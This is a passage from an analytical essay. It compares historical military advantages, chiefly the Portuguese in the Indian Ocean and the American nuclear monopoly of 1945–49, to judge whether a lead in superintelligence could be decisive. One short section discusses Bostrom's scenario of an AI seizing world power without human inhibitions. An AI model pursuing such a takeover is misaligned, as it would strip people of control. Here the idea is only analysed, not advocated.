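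This was profitable, but Portugal conquered none of the major empires around the ocean. The king of Hormuz kept his throne and paid tribute. Bijapur lost Goa but survived until 1686, when the Mughals annexed it. The Portuguese naval advantage lasted about a century, until the Dutch and English arrived with similar ships and more money. An English and Persian force took Hormuz in 1622, and the Dutch took Malacca in 1641.

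### Sharman's argument and the case against it

The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. In his view, they controlled the sea by default, because the great Asian empires cared mainly about land, and the Portuguese could survive as long as they deferred to those empires and did not threaten anything important to them. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, also stresses the role of local allies and points out that overseas expeditions lacked the large armies and new tactics of European warfare.

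China withdrew its great fleets from the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* says that this left no major power able to dominate the sea lanes. Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy* adds that non-Western powers with equivalent technology almost never used large-scale naval force for commercial advantage. Macau is a good example of the deference Sharman describes.

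The best case against Sharman is that several powers did care about the sea and still lost. Calicut fought the Portuguese for decades, and Gujarat, Egypt and the Ottomans all sent fleets against them. *Merchants and Rulers in Gujarat* (Pearson, 2023) also argues that the Portuguese had a profound impact. They never achieved their monopoly, but they dominated much of Gujarat's sea trade for decades. StrategyPage's review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* also complains that he does not properly explain how the British conquered India in the eighteenth century.

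Both sides seem to be partly right. Better ships and guns explain why the Portuguese won most of their battles at sea, but indifference helps explain why the largest empires never used their full strength against them. The Ottomans sent 25 galleys towards Hormuz in 1552 but had more than 200 at Lepanto, in the Mediterranean, in 1571. Distance was part of the reason, since the Ottomans had to transport timber overland to build ships at Suez. The Mughals, who had little navy, found it cheaper to accept Portuguese passes than to build a fleet.

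Sharman's explanation makes Afonso a weaker precedent for AI. The Portuguese lasted partly because they took tolls that the richest governments in Asia could safely ignore, but a rival's superintelligence would be much harder to ignore.

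## The American nuclear monopoly: bombs, bombers and war plans

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. For most of those four years, though, the United States had few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and poor information about where to drop them.

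### How many bombs there were

The size of the stockpile was so secret that most of the officers planning its use did not know it. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and someone present remembered him looking "grim and gray". Two years later Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked in a speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his complaint that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the number.

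In 1982 the historian David Alan Rosenberg published the totals up to 1948, and the Energy Department later released official figures. The table shows them alongside the approximate number of aircraft that could carry the bombs.

| Date | Bombs in stock | Bombers able to carry them |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | 46 or fewer |
| Mid-1946 | 9 | 23 (end of year) |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | 22 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 | About 30 |
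| Mid-1949 | 170 | About 60 (end of 1948) |
| Mid-1950 | 299 | Over 200 |

(Some lists give 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Those numbers are the midpoints between one summer's total and the next, so they are best read as estimates for December. On the same reckoning, the United States had about 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its own.)

Even these totals overstate the early arsenal, because they count sets of parts. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but nobody had assembled any.

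### Why there were so few

Nearly all the plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Their graphite was swelling under the radiation, and nobody knew how long they would last. In March 1946 engineers shut down the oldest one to keep it as a backup and ran the other two at reduced power.

Hanford also made the polonium for the initiators, the small devices that started the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its radioactivity every 138 days, so the United States needed a working reactor just to keep its existing bombs usable.

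The bombs were copies of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Each weighed about four and a half tonnes, and specialists had to assemble it by hand shortly before use. Many of the people who knew how to do this had gone home after the war. In early 1948 the country had two assembly teams, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a history written for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Each team needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb, so together they could have prepared 40 to 60 bombs in a month if nothing went wrong. Once assembled, a bomb had to reach its target soon because its batteries ran down.

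Production improved quickly from 1948. That spring, tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, proved designs that used scarce plutonium and uranium more efficiently. Factories then began making a bomb designed for mass production. The stockpile grew by 11 bombs in the 18 months to mid-1947 and by 120 in the year to mid-1949.

### Aircraft, crews and bases

In the first years, the B-29 was the only bomber that could carry the atomic bomb, and it needed a special frame and hook in its bomb bay. When the war ended, 46 aircraft had been fitted with them. By the end of 1946, half of those were out of service. The Army Air Forces had created Strategic Air Command in March 1946 to run long-range bombing, but demobilization had taken most of its experienced men. According to Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), only two of the Air Force's 55 groups counted as operationally effective in 1947.

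Secrecy made training difficult. For the 1946 tests at Bikini, the Army Air Forces trained one bomb commander and ten officers in assembly and loading. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs themselves, so Strategic Air Command would have had to collect them from civilians before it could go to war. In 1948 its commander, General George Kenney, warned that it might take five days to get one armed bomber into the air and 30 days to mount an attack with a full group.

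A B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return. It needed bases in Britain, Okinawa or Egypt, and the Soviet army might have overrun or bombed some of them within weeks. Britain wanted 30 days' warning to set up anti-aircraft defences around its airfields, and in 1949 there was still no firm agreement on American use of those airfields. Planners considered one-way flights to the most distant targets, after which the crews would bail out or ditch.

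No fighter could escort the bombers that far, so the crews would have depended on darkness, bad weather and decoys. They would also have had trouble finding their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had listed about 4,000 industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but the photographs and descriptions in its target folders were old and often wrong. Much of its newer information came from interviews with Germans, Austrians and Japanese who had fought the Soviet Union.

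General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, and in January 1949 he ordered the whole command to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. The crews had to fly at high altitude at night and aim by radar. He gave them photographs of Dayton from 1938, because the command's pictures of Soviet cities were about as old. No aircraft completed the mission as planned. Many turned back with mechanical faults, and those that reached Dayton missed their aiming points by an average of about two miles.

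The city was friendly, and nobody was shooting. LeMay replaced most of the senior officers with men who had served under him in the war, and had crews practise over American cities until they improved. Battle thinks the command still needed several years to become as good as its later reputation suggests.

### Five plans for war with the Soviet Union

The military planned for more bombs than it had. In September 1945, when there was material for one or two, Army Air Forces planners asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, considered that excessive. In 1947 the Air Staff chose 49 targets and calculated that 100 explosions would destroy them. Because it expected to lose up to half the bombers, it asked for 200 bombs, about 15 times the existing stock.

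The war plans became more detailed as the stockpile grew. Historians usually give the number of cities in Halfmoon and Offtackle and the number of bombs in Trojan.

| Plan | Date | Bombs | Targets | Bombs in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher | 1946 | No fixed number | 17 oil-producing cities | 9 |
| Broiler | Late 1947 | 34, then more if needed | 24 cities | About 30 |
| Halfmoon | May 1948 | 50 | 20 cities | About 50 |
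| Trojan | Winter 1948–49 | 133 | 70 cities | 110 to 170 |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 292 | 104 cities | About 235 |

The Pincher series of studies made 17 cities the first targets for atomic bombs because they produced 67% of Soviet oil. An Air Force general admitted that there would not be enough aircraft to carry out the plan in the near future.

**Broiler** was the first plan to set out a detailed atomic attack on cities. It called for 34 bombs, seven of them on Moscow. If the first attack did not stop Soviet industry, the bombers would repeat it. Nobody had told the planners the real number of bombs, so they assumed they would have at least 100, but there were barely 50 by June 1948.

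Halfmoon was the first joint emergency plan approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. It assumed that the Soviet Union would overrun most of Western Europe while American bombers attacked from Britain, Okinawa and the Middle East. The Air Force thought it could deliver 30 bombs in the first month, and later raised its goal to 50 in 46 days, which would have used the entire stockpile.

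**Trojan** raised the number of target cities from 20 to 70. Strategic Air Command planned to hit 30 of them within 14 days and meanwhile photograph the other 40, because it did not know enough about them to attack. It would bomb those 40 by day 30. By then it would have used most of the bombs available at the start of the war.

**Offtackle** replaced Trojan in December 1949. According to Condit's official history of the Joint Chiefs, it called for 292 atomic bombs and 17,610 tons of conventional bombs in the first three months of war. Rosenberg writes that 72 of the atomic bombs were a reserve for second attacks. Condit also reports that the planners wanted an 85% chance of destroying each key industrial target they bombed, which does not mean they expected 85% of the bombs to arrive.

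The number of bombs in the war plans and the number in stock thus converged in 1948, mostly because planners had lowered their demands to match the stockpile. The stockpile reached the Air Staff's figure of 200 only in the second half of 1949, around the time the monopoly ended.

Offtackle also shows that the planners did not believe they could win with the atomic attack alone. They did not expect to hold Western Europe, even with 292 atomic bombs and British help. They planned for Allied armies to return about two years into the war, with 41 American divisions, in an invasion much like those of the Second World War. Meanwhile, the Air Force would drop almost 250,000 tons of conventional bombs.

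### The Harmon report

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs whether American bombers would reach their targets in the Soviet Union, and what would happen to the country if they did. A committee of six officers, two from each service, took up the second question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee gave its answer in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) on 12 May 1949, when the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs.

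The committee studied the first 30 days of Trojan and assumed that every bomb reached its target area. It also assumed a bombing accuracy of 3,000 feet. The more complete copy of the report by Harmon and colleagues gives this figure as a "circular error probable", meaning that half of the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Four months earlier, the average miss at Dayton had been about three times as large. The report therefore describes a result close to the best the United States could have hoped for.

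The committee had wanted to work out the damage bomb by bomb, but it did not have enough information about Soviet factories. It used two rougher methods instead:

1. For seven important industries, it compared the location of known plants with the expected area of damage around each aiming point.
2. For industry as a whole, it calculated how much of the built-up area of Soviet cities the bombs would destroy, and assumed that industry was spread across that area in the same way.

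For the seven industries, it gave the following estimates of the share of capacity that would suffer severe damage. (Aviation petrol is part of the oil industry, and aircraft and engines are counted separately. The seventh industry, railways, has no percentage because the committee expected only limited damage to the lines.)

| Industry | Severe damage |
|---|---|
| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| High-grade aviation petrol | 70–95% |
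| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | Negligible |

The second method produced an estimate of heavy damage to 20 to 30% of Soviet industry. The committee raised this to 30 to 40% to allow for casualties, disruption and factories' dependence on one another, so the report's best-known figure rests partly on judgement. The committee also estimated up to 2.7 million dead and another four million casualties among the 28 million people in the 70 cities.

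The committee thought the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the Communist leadership's control. It expected most Soviet people to become angrier with the United States and more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken later as they ran out of fuel, then aircraft and other equipment, but the committee could not say when because it did not know how much they had stored.

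The committee called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and said the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". It thought the shock would create a crisis that the Allies could exploit, but only if they followed up promptly with other forces. The Allies did not have those forces in 1949. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions in 1948 against fewer than 20 American and European ones, although many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength.

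Other Americans expected much more of the bomb. Kenney had written in 1947 that an atomic war would be over in days. Dark Horse, a plan for a war in 1951, projected that even a partly successful attack with 53 bombs would halt the Soviet advance. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of Harmon's conclusions but cautioned that nobody could firmly predict how the Soviet people would react.

That caution was fair, since Japan had surrendered within days of two bombs. But Japan had already lost its navy and most of its trade, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Between 1941 and 1945, the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people and much of its best industrial land, and kept fighting. German arms production also rose under Allied bombing until 1944, as the committee noted, though atomic bombs would have done damage much faster. On balance, the committee's prediction looks more likely than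 Kenney's.

### How many bombs would have arrived

Forrestal's first question caused more trouble because the services' budgets depended on the answer. The Air Force wanted money for bombers, and the Navy wanted it for aircraft carriers. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, was "absolutely certain" that his crews could drop the bomb where and when they wanted. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, doubted that unescorted bombers could fly deep into the Soviet Union and find targets whose positions were uncertain.

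The Joint Chiefs gave the question to a new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which reported in February 1950. By then, Offtackle called for 370 medium bombers and 54 of the new long-range B-36s. According to Wainstein, the group found that the Air Force could not carry out the whole bombing programme, but could complete the atomic part if Soviet air defences were not much better than assumed and if it first obtained overseas bases, fuel stocks and nearly all the military's transport aircraft.

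A simple multiplication shows how much the force had improved:

bombs on target = stockpile × share of bombers that arrive × reliability

The Air Staff's 1947 allowance for losses gives a low arrival rate of 50%. Dark Horse projected that surrounding each bomb carrier with ten decoys would put 70 to 80% of bombs on target, so 75% is the high rate. The 90% reliability rate is an assumption that allows for bombs that failed to explode or that crews dropped in the wrong place. Given the results at Dayton, this rate looks high for 1948.

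| | Mid-1948 | Mid-1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 50 | 299 |
| Half the bombers arrive | 50 × 0.5 × 0.9 = about 23 | 299 × 0.5 × 0.9 = about 135 |
| Three-quarters arrive | 50 × 0.75 × 0.9 = about 34 | 299 × 0.75 × 0.9 = about 202 |

The attack in 1948 would have put at most a quarter of Trojan's 133 bombs on target. Harmon's committee calculated that a quarter would kill about 750,000 people and destroy or heavily damage 3% of the area of the larger Soviet cities. That would have been a terrible disaster, but it could not have stopped an army already on its way to the English Channel. In the low case, the attack would also have used up most of the bomber force, since losing one bomber for every two flights would have meant losing 25 of about 30 aircraft in fifty flights.

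By 1950 even the low case matches the full Trojan attack and exceeds the 100 explosions the Air Staff wanted in 1947. The high case is about one and a half times as large as Trojan. But the bombs would have arrived over about three months, giving the Soviet Union time to repair factories and move people out of the cities.

### When the arsenal could decide a war

By the Air Staff's standard of 100 explosions, the force was ready in 1950, five years after the first test. This is the earliest reasonable date for a war against the Soviet Union. (A few bombs might have decided a war against a small country much sooner.)

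The standard is probably too low, because Harmon's committee had examined a larger attack and did not expect it to produce a surrender or save Western Europe. Wainstein describes American strategic forces as still weak at the end of 1950, and many Air Force officers doubted that these forces could deter a major Soviet attack. Since that summer, Strategic Air Command had also been expected to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground and slow the Soviet army, in addition to bombing industry.

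The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led Congress and Truman to pay for a much larger force. The stockpile reached 438 bombs in mid-1951 and 841 in mid-1952. By then, the United States could have repeated the Trojan attack several times, with better bombs and much better crews. Nobody tested whether that would have been enough, but 1952 is a more plausible date than 1950 for an arsenal that could decide a war with the Soviet Union. The fielding time was therefore at least five years and probably about seven, longer than the four years the monopoly lasted.

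The United States could have built its atomic force faster. Truman held military spending to about $15 billion a year when the services were asking for $29 billion, and the Air Force still had no full plan for atomic war in March 1948. The pace picked up after the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin that year. If the government had set out in 1945 to build a war-winning force, it might have saved a year or two on aircraft, crews and assembly teams. Hanford would have been harder to speed up with more money, because the engineers there first had to learn how to keep the reactors running.

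## What the nuclear monopoly achieved and how the Soviet Union answered it

The United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with atomic bombs before about 1950, but Truman hoped to benefit from the bomb without dropping it again. The historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* argues that Truman bombed Hiroshima mainly to make Japan surrender, but also expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin. Stalin believed the Americans wanted to deny him gains in the Far East and get the upper hand in the postwar settlement, and he was determined not to let them.

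### Bargaining with the bomb

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in London in September 1945 to discuss the peace. At a reception, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. According to the online encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, Molotov made several dismissive jokes in return. The Americans had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise, but it made them more stubborn. Stalin, who called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness", thought any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

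The next attempt was the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed in June 1946. It called for an international authority that would control atomic energy and could punish, possibly with an atomic attack, any country that broke its promise not to make nuclear weapons. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months, with no inspections.

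Neither side could safely accept the other's plan. Weapons and Warfare points out that Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union stop its project early, while the United States might have found a way at a late stage to keep its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the only country that had any bombs and left nobody to check on Soviet work. In a memorandum of early 1946, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that even a 99% effective inspection system would be no guarantee, and that no great power was likely to trust reports from foreign inspectors.

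The monopoly also did not loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe. While the United States was the only nuclear power, Communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and, in February 1948, Czechoslovakia. Stalin did pull his troops out of northern Iran in 1946 under diplomatic pressure, but Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union.

Truman came closest during the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In July he sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. American Foreign Relations says that the aircraft "may have been modified" to carry atomic bombs. Holloway says they were not, which is more likely because so few American bombers could carry them.

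American and British aircraft supplied West Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have discouraged him from shooting at the transport planes, and officials in both the Truman and Eisenhower administrations believed that atomic diplomacy had worked. But the bombers did not make him reopen the roads, which he did ten months later, after the airlift had shown the city could hold out.

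### Coercion and deterrence

The monopoly achieved very little as a tool of coercion. In its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States won no major concession from the Soviet Union on Germany, Eastern Europe or the control of atomic energy.

The nuclear monopoly may have worked better as a deterrent. The Soviet army could probably have overrun most of Western Europe in these years, but it never tried. Deterring an attack is easier than forcing a concession. Stalin could comply with a warning not to attack by doing nothing, and nobody would see him back down. Giving up Poland would have been a public humiliation, and he had good reason to doubt that Americans would start a war over it.

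However, nobody can show that the bomb prevented an attack, because Stalin may never have wanted one so soon after the war with Germany. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that American studies at the time predicted the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years and would start one only if it miscalculated the risks.

Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more careful to avoid war and less willing to compromise. He also thinks it changed American policy by giving the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, a promise it made in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. That promise may be the monopoly's most important result, but it helped to hold an existing line, which falls far short of dominating a rival.

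### How the Soviet Union answered

Stalin's most effective answer to the American nuclear monopoly was his army, which had been in the middle of Germany since May 1945, before the first atomic test. If the United States had attacked Soviet cities with atomic bombs, that army would probably have occupied America's allies. The Soviet Union later reorganized its ground and air forces for large offensives and strengthened its air defences against American bombers.

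In September 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. In private he took them more seriously. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he had signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme under Lavrenti Beria, his security chief.

Weapons and Warfare attributes the first Soviet bomb to the Soviet scientists' own hard work, a detailed account of American methods that the United States had published, and spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team that worked on the American bomb. It was essentially a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

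The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. But it could not make many more bombs at first, and its arsenal was still far smaller than the American one. Holloway reports that the Soviets had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November and for a third on 28 December.

Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same war as the Americans did. Holloway concludes from fragmentary evidence that in 1950 they expected the United States to begin with atomic bombing, which would fail to defeat the Soviet Union, while Soviet armies drove the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

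### When Americans expected the Soviet bomb

American officials thought the monopoly would last much longer than it did.

| Forecast, target or event | Date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Target set by the Soviet government in 1946 | About the start of 1948 |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 |
| Joint Chiefs, early 1946, for a great power with foreign equipment | 1951–53 |
| American consensus on the earliest probable date | 1953 |
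| Joint Chiefs, early 1946, for a great power without foreign equipment | 1961–66 |

The consensus date comes from *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence. The Soviet test came roughly four years earlier than Washington expected at the time. *American Foreign Relations* puts the gap at fifteen years, but that matches only the Joint Chiefs' longest estimate from 1946.

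Houghton finds the failure surprising because American intelligence had done so well against Germany. In 1944 the intelligence unit of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, correctly reported that the Germans would not have one before the war ended. The government dismantled the unit after the war and was slow to rebuild it. Analysts had almost no information from inside the Soviet Union, so they based their guesses on how long the work had taken the Americans and Germans.

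The Joint Chiefs had also misjudged what the Soviet Union would need. They thought the real secret of the bomb was industrial skill, particularly "top notch" American management. They assumed outside help would come as specialized machinery from advanced countries, but much of the help the Soviet Union received came as documents.

The mistake made waiting seem safe. In the summer of 1948, an American official who trusted the consensus would have thought the monopoly had about five years left, but it had just over one.

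### Proposals to use the monopoly while it lasted

Several well-known people wanted the United States to use the monopoly before it ended, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom many remember as a pacifist. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation with a monopoly of atomic force and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after having time to consider, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find."

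*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, a study of his statements, concludes that he did not. It argues that he wanted to use a conditional threat of war to prevent one, and that he preferred a negotiated agreement even when he thought one was unlikely. Threatening war is different from advocating it, but the difference would have mattered less if Stalin had refused, because Russell would then have had to choose between fighting and admitting a bluff. When he first made the proposal, the United States had about two bombs. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, suggested inviting the Soviets to join and going ahead without them if they declined.

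The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, argued more bluntly that the United States should attack first, because he expected war to be inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal. People often quote him as saying that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

Support for preventive war was more common inside the armed forces than official policy suggests. Gentile describes a classified memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini tests advised the government to rethink what counts as aggression and to be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the paragraphs containing this advice before sending the report to Truman, so that he would consider them carefully. They told him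 the decision was political and did not argue against the advice.

The most famous public calls for war came in the late summer of 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in August that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* (1950) quoted General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, as then claiming that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, removed Anderson from his post. Time summarized the case for war as the argument that American superiority would never be greater than it was in 1950, which would have applied just as well in 1948.

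Truman rejected preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile adds that preventive war went against the American ideal of never striking first, and that nobody could say whether hostile speeches would be enough to justify it or whether the Soviet Union would have to own a bomb.

### Could not or would not

Aschenbrenner's analogy depends on whether the United States was unable to dominate the Soviet Union or only unwilling. If it was unable, its four-year lead in nuclear weapons was too short. Otherwise, a less scrupulous government might have succeeded with the same lead.

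Officials at the time gave both reasons. Paul Nitze of the State Department considered preventive war in NSC 68, a policy paper he wrote in early 1950. He thought an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. He also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

The United States had too few bombs partly by choice, but even a president determined to attack would probably not have had a large enough force until 1948 or 1949, just before the monopoly ended.

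The United States would have had a better chance if it had demanded less than surrender. To stay the only nuclear power, it needed only to make Stalin close his atomic plants and admit inspectors, and a threat to a few cities might have been enough. This is the best argument that it could have kept its monopoly. But the Americans knew so little about the Soviet programme that they could hardly have bombed the right plants, or known whether inspectors had seen them all. Stalin had also spent four years showing that he would not give way to pressure, and his army could have retaliated in Europe.

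So until about 1949 the United States mostly could not. After that it had far more bombs, and unwillingness became the more important reason.

### American superiority after 1949

The strongest case for the nuclear analogy comes from the years after the monopoly ended. The American lead kept growing, because the United States was adding hundreds of bombs a year while the Soviet Union was making its first few. By 1952 Truman had almost quadrupled military spending. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* that American leaders expected to lose this superiority soon, and that this expectation strongly influenced their policy from 1949 to 1954. According to a discussion of his work on the history forum H-Diplo/ISSF, he also thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believe.

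Nitze put a date on the end of American superiority. In NSC 68 he named 1954 as the year when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to lay waste to Britain or devastate vital centres in North America. Taking his forecast as one possible answer time, and 1950 or 1952 as the year when the American force was ready, gives these windows:

| What counts as the Soviet answer | Year | Window if the US was ready in 1950 | Window if the US was ready in 1952 |
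|---|---|---|---|
| An army able to overrun Western Europe | 1945 | None | None |
| The first atomic test | 1949 | None | None |
| Enough bombs to devastate Britain or American cities | 1954 | 4 years | 2 years |

The bottom row is the strongest case for the analogy, and it is not absurd. The Soviet army also became a weaker counterweight to American nuclear weapons in these years, as NATO rearmed and the United States developed small atomic weapons for use against troops. If there was a usable window, it opened five to seven years after the first test and lasted two to four years.

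The United States did little with its nuclear advantage. The rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

Meanwhile, the United States was fighting in Korea against two countries with no nuclear weapons, North Korea and China. In 1950, opponents of Chinese intervention feared that the United States would use the bomb. Supporters replied that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the United States, although the Soviet arsenal was tiny. China sent its army, and the United States accepted a stalemate.

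American officials studied using atomic bombs in Korea several times and kept finding difficulties. Korea had few good targets, and bombing China would have widened the war. Truman wanted to keep the bombs for Europe, where he expected the main Soviet attack. The historian Stanley Weintraub thinks Truman also feared that using a bomb without decisive results would make later threats less credible.

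Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to use the bomb. In March 1953 he told his advisers that "somehow or other" the taboo on atomic weapons would have to go. His administration hinted that it might use them in Korea, and he later said that the threat had produced the armistice that July. Holloway gives more weight to Stalin's death in March.

Superiority seems to have been no more useful in later crises. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines four of them, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and finds that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. But by then every opponent had either its own bombs or an ally that did, so these crises are weaker evidence about a monopoly than about superiority over a nuclear rival.

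### How writers on AI use the case

Bostrom thought that any decisive American advantage might have outlasted the monopoly. He described two ways the United States could have tried to create a single world power. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to attack any country that started its own nuclear programme, or it could have negotiated a world authority with sole control of the weapons, as Baruch tried to do. He attributed its failure to do either largely to how human governments behave. They dislike gambling with what they already have, accept moral limits, and have members who disagree, whereas an AI might have none of these inhibitions.

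That explanation rests mainly on American unwillingness to use the advantage. It fits a scenario in which an AI takes power for itself better than it fits Aschenbrenner's, in which the American government stays in charge, because a president with superintelligence might be as reluctant as Truman was.

Other writers on AI have disagreed about whether the United States could have done it. In one online debate, an AI researcher tentatively estimated that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive and that two years would have been too short. The researcher argued that the jump in energy from chemical to nuclear explosives was so large that a four-year lead was worth far more than in any other technology. A critic replied that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and that jet fighters could have shot down the slow bombers that carried them.

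Another participant objected that this standard was too high, arguing that with factories still running at wartime levels, the United States could have had a dozen usable bombs, and that dropping a few on enemy capitals and arms factories might have made governments surrender. That is hard to believe, because Harmon's committee expected no surrender even after a much larger attack. The critic was closer to the truth about those four years, although a lead of eight or ten years would have been different.

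The critic also thought nuclear weapons were a poor guide to AI, because bombs take years to mass-produce while anyone can copy software. This is a good objection for an AI that does its damage by hacking, but not for one that must first design a weapon for factories to build.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) says the bomb gave the United States "unparalleled international influence". The essay is adapted from a report on the "Manhattan Trap", which Katzke and Futerman also write about. There is little evidence of that influence in American dealings with the Soviet Union during the four years of the monopoly. The essay's claim that the arms race that followed left Americans in more danger than before the bomb existed is better supported. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear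 war at between one in three and even.

An essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, accepts part of the analogy, that superintelligence might bring a sudden advantage, for example by disabling an enemy's command systems. But the bomb's effect was immediate and visible to everyone, while technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread. The bomb also had no aims of its own, so its owners never had to worry that it would turn against them.

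The essay's most useful point is that the two sides in a race for superintelligence might not know who was ahead. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet nuclear test, so the United States learned within weeks that it had lost its monopoly. Despite this evidence, some senior American officials did not want to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and a government could misjudge both when its lead began and when it ended.

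## What the cases share, where they differ and which cases are left out

The five precedents compared in the table span almost 500 years, and the leads range from four years to several thousand. For Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean, answer times and windows start at first contact, because the winners' weapons were ready long before their opponents saw them.

| | Gulf War | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean | Nuclear monopoly |
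|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | 20–30 years in aircraft and sensors, less in tanks | Thousands of years, by Devereaux's estimate | Much the same as in Mexico | Heavier ship guns and stronger forts | Four years |
| Fielding time | 13–20 years | Centuries | Centuries | About 20 years for the guns, 90 for the whole system | 5–7 years |
| Answer time | Almost 50 years (China) | No lasting answer before the capital fell | 3½ years, in the mountains only | 4 years in China, about a century at sea elsewhere | None (Soviet army), 4 years (first bomb) or 9 years (an arsenal) |
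| Usable window | About 25 years against China | Over 2 years | About 3½ years | At most 4 years in China, about a century at sea elsewhere | None, or 2–4 years |
| Allies | A large coalition and Saudi bases | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Huanca, Cañari and Huascar's supporters | Indian soldiers and sailors | Britain and an exposed Western Europe |
| Opponent's condition | Outnumbered, with many deserters | Resentful subject towns, then smallpox | Epidemic and civil war | Separate ports and distracted empires | Exhausted, but with a huge army in Europe |
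| Gains | Kuwait | The capital and its tribute | The capital in a year, the last Inca state after 40 | A few ports and tolls | No major concession |

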